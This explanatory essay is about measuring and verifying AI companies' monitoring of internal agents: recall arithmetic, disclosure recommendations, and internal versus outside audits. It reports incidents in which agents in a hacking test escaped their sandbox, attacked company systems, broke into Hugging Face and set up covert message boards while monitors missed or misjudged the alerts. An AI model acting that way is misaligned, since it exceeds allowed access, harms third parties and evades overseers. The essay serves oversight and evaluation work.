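The decision on Saturday, June 27, may have looked reasonable at the time. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, so staff would have expected some behavior that looks like hacking and had an innocent explanation for almost anything the tool could flag. Companies that run such tests should list beforehand the actions that are outside the test, such as contacting other agents or reaching the internet, so that the person on call at a weekend doesn't have to decide.

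Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the break-in either. By July 6, OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents got out through one that nobody had found before. They also set up a new message board. The May warning may have been more valuable. OpenAI says the agents that set up the new board had been trained while the first board and the internet access were available, and that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication. If OpenAI had stopped the training in May, its agents might have been less likely to try the same thing in July. This is speculative, but OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

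The July 19 alert was about the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which were separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators following up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, and OpenAI's systems appeared in its investigation. The tool should get credit for the investigation it started, but counting the alert as a catch of the break-in would overstate the tool's recall. A fair test set would list the two attacks separately and score the attacks on OpenAI's systems as a catch and the Hugging Face break-in as a miss.

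OpenAI's later replay of its auto-review mode can't show whether a person reading the flags in July would have stopped the test. OpenAI's plan for preventing similar incidents does address how people respond to flags, since one of its four parts is to centralize and strengthen incident response.

### Checking the alerts that reviewers dismissed

Staff can check for mistakes like this by sampling dismissed flags, just as they sample unflagged sessions. In the million-session month, reviewers confirmed 400 of 2,000 flags as risky and dismissed the other 1,600. Suppose a second team re-reads 160 randomly chosen dismissals and decides that four were risky. That suggests about 40 of the 1,600 dismissals were wrong, so the reviewers recognized about 400 of 440 risky flags, or 91%.

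If the monitor also missed 100 risky sessions, there were 540 in total. It flagged 440 of them, or 81%, but reviewers confirmed only 400, or 74%. The 160 extra reviews would take about 13 hours at five minutes each, far less time than reading tens of thousands of unflagged sessions. Four wrong dismissals are too few for a precise estimate, but reading them would show why the reviewers were wrong.

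The second team shouldn't know the first team's reasons. If it had read that the June 27 activity was part of a hacking test, it might have accepted the same explanation.

### What GovAI wants companies to publish

GovAI looked at what companies disclose about offline monitoring of their internal AI agents. As far as it knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything. It concluded that outsiders couldn't judge how effective either company's monitoring was overall, and made five recommendations:

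1. Publish the share of model outputs that the company monitors, for each type of deployment.
2. Publish the share of synthetic attacks (planted cases) that get through the automated pipeline to human review.
3. Publish the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate.
4. Publish the delay between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they stand for.

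The first three closely match the stages in the earlier multiplication, and the fourth helps outsiders judge whether a company would act in time.

Anthropic's August report does much of what GovAI asks for on coverage, since it gives separate rates for different kinds of traffic. OpenAI gives a single figure, less than 0.1% unmonitored, with no separate rate for research workloads, where the Hugging Face incident began.

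On the second recommendation, GovAI criticizes Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. In the imaginary company above, this would be like publishing the 80% and leaving out the filter. The figure of about 50 runs a week reaching manual review doesn't show how often attacks get that far, because it is a count and not a share. If the monitor flagged 60 real attacks a year and the filter forwarded 50 of them, researchers would see most of the flagged attacks. If the filter forwarded only five, they would still be reading about 50 runs a week. OpenAI's equivalent figure, for cases that employees had reported, doesn't cover the later stages either.

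The process failed on June 27 after people had read the alert, which shows why the third recommendation matters. A company could plant a case that looks like ordinary testing and see whether the person on call escalates it. This would be awkward for the staff involved, so the company should use the results to improve its instructions, not to judge individuals.

Both companies have published useful dates for particular incidents, but these don't meet the fourth recommendation. Incidents serious enough to publish are a biased sample, since an attack the company stopped within minutes might never get a report. The typical delay could be much shorter than nine days, or much longer if the company hasn't yet discovered some attacks. Planted cases would give a fairer figure because the tester knows when each one started.

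None of the five figures would reveal how to get past a monitor. If a company worries that publishing a very low coverage rate for one kind of traffic would draw attackers to it, the company could increase coverage of that traffic first.

### The case for a company measuring itself

A company's own staff can see every transcript, know which systems exist and can follow up a suspicious result the same day. They can also read material that the company couldn't easily show anyone else, including customers' conversations and details of unpatched weaknesses. Anthropic left its monitors' specific weaknesses out of the public report to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. Sharing such details with an outside reviewer increases the risk of a leak.

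The August report is evidence that a company can find and admit serious faults. Nobody outside Anthropic is reported to have known about the 11-month classifier gap. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticizes many of the report's arguments but writes that it contains alarming information the company didn't have to disclose. He adds the condition that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst of it, which readers can't check.

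Self-measurement also depends on the company noticing its own problems. Anthropic argues in its report that its monitoring would probably detect seriously misbehaving models. thezvi objects that Anthropic didn't notice the real break-ins during its cybersecurity evaluations until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review those evaluations. In other cases the first sign came from an outside tip (the contractors' key), the damage (the deleted jobs) or the victim (the Hugging Face break-in). These examples show that a company shouldn't treat a lack of flags as confirmation that nothing is wrong. They can't show how often monitors fail, because problems that monitors catch early rarely become public.

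The staff who measure a monitor may also have a conflict of interest, because they may have built it and a poor result could delay a product. The Next Web describes an unusual attempt to deal with this, in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of the section on misalignment had misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, Claude called the section candid and largely faithful. It also criticized one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident rather than describing it in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

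This gave readers information they would not otherwise have had. But it isn't independent verification, because Claude was reviewing an assessment of Claude models for the company that trains it, as Claude pointed out. Anthropic also chose what the model could read and what to publish. A model is probably most useful here for quickly finding disagreements between a draft and a company's own records, which a person can then investigate.

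### The case for outside verification

Outsiders can look for weaknesses that a company's staff have stopped noticing. ai.rud.is reports that a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 testing Anthropic's internal monitoring as an attacker would, and found several new vulnerabilities. The staff who designed the monitoring had presumably looked for such problems already. Anthropic has since fixed some of the vulnerabilities.

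Outside checks can also make a company's claims more precise. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on April 7 and corrected it three days later to say that the red-teaming had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. The correction matters because a test of one component measures at most one of the rates being multiplied. An outside reviewer who asks which stages a test covered could catch such an error before publication.

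METR (2026) also directly reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of AI automating AI research. It published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated changes Anthropic was expected to make, and it recommends reading the original review. Publishing both is good practice because if a company can revise its report in response to criticism and only the final review appears, readers can't tell what the reviewer objected to.

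METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence behind its judgment. METR used public information, its own earlier measurements of Claude models, and a non-public document from Anthropic. That document included an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Readers can see from the list that METR had evidence the public didn't, and that Anthropic selected some of it. But the review covered one section about a different risk, so it doesn't verify Anthropic's monitoring.

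Outsiders without access to a company's records can only ask questions. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, an AI security company, had seen unusual activity before July 23. The answer would show whether Anthropic failed to detect the incidents or failed to escalate them. In a second letter, he wrote that Anthropic's reply had not addressed this question, and asked it again after OpenAI revealed that one of its teams had seen warning signs in May.

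Outside auditors can miss risks too. If they had checked Anthropic's monitoring in February using the company's list of risks, they would probably also have overlooked the contractor platforms, which weren't on the list. Auditors need a list from another source, such as an inventory of every system that can call a model. If an engineer changes a setting the week after a three-week test, the auditor's conclusion may no longer hold, so outside audits can't replace the company's own daily checks.

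### When rules require someone to check

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing severe risks, allows for outside review of the company's risk reports but seldom requires it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that version 3.0 requires review by an independent third party when the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic itself decides that it has significantly redacted the report.

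In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, gained some of this power. Anthropic (2026) states that the Trust can now request an external review of any risk report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has separate provisions on the selection of reviewers, their access and the content of their reviews. But the Trust did not request a review of the August report, even though it corrected the previous one. thezvi thinks the Trust should request a review next time at the latest, which seems a modest thing to ask.

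European Union law also puts most of the work on the company. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have a documented plan for collecting and analyzing data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which regulators can demand to see. The article doesn't require providers to have the monitoring data independently audited, or to publish recall or any of GovAI's figures.

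Many risk monitors would also fall outside it. Sepsis software that counts as a medical device would probably be high-risk. But the Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and a monitor that watches a company's own AI agents doesn't clearly match any of the listed uses.

### An outside test that keeps the details private

A company can allow verification without giving up secrecy by letting an outside evaluator plant 100 harmless test cases over six months, in places the evaluator picks from the billing records. As in any live test, only one or two senior people would know which cases were planted.

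At the end, the company and the evaluator would jointly publish the number of cases that got through each stage. For the imaginary company, this would be 90 examined, 72 flagged, 63 passed on by the filter, 50 escalated by reviewers and 45 acted on in time. The evaluator would privately give the company the details of the 55 failures. After the company had fixed those failures, the evaluator would repeat the test with new cases.
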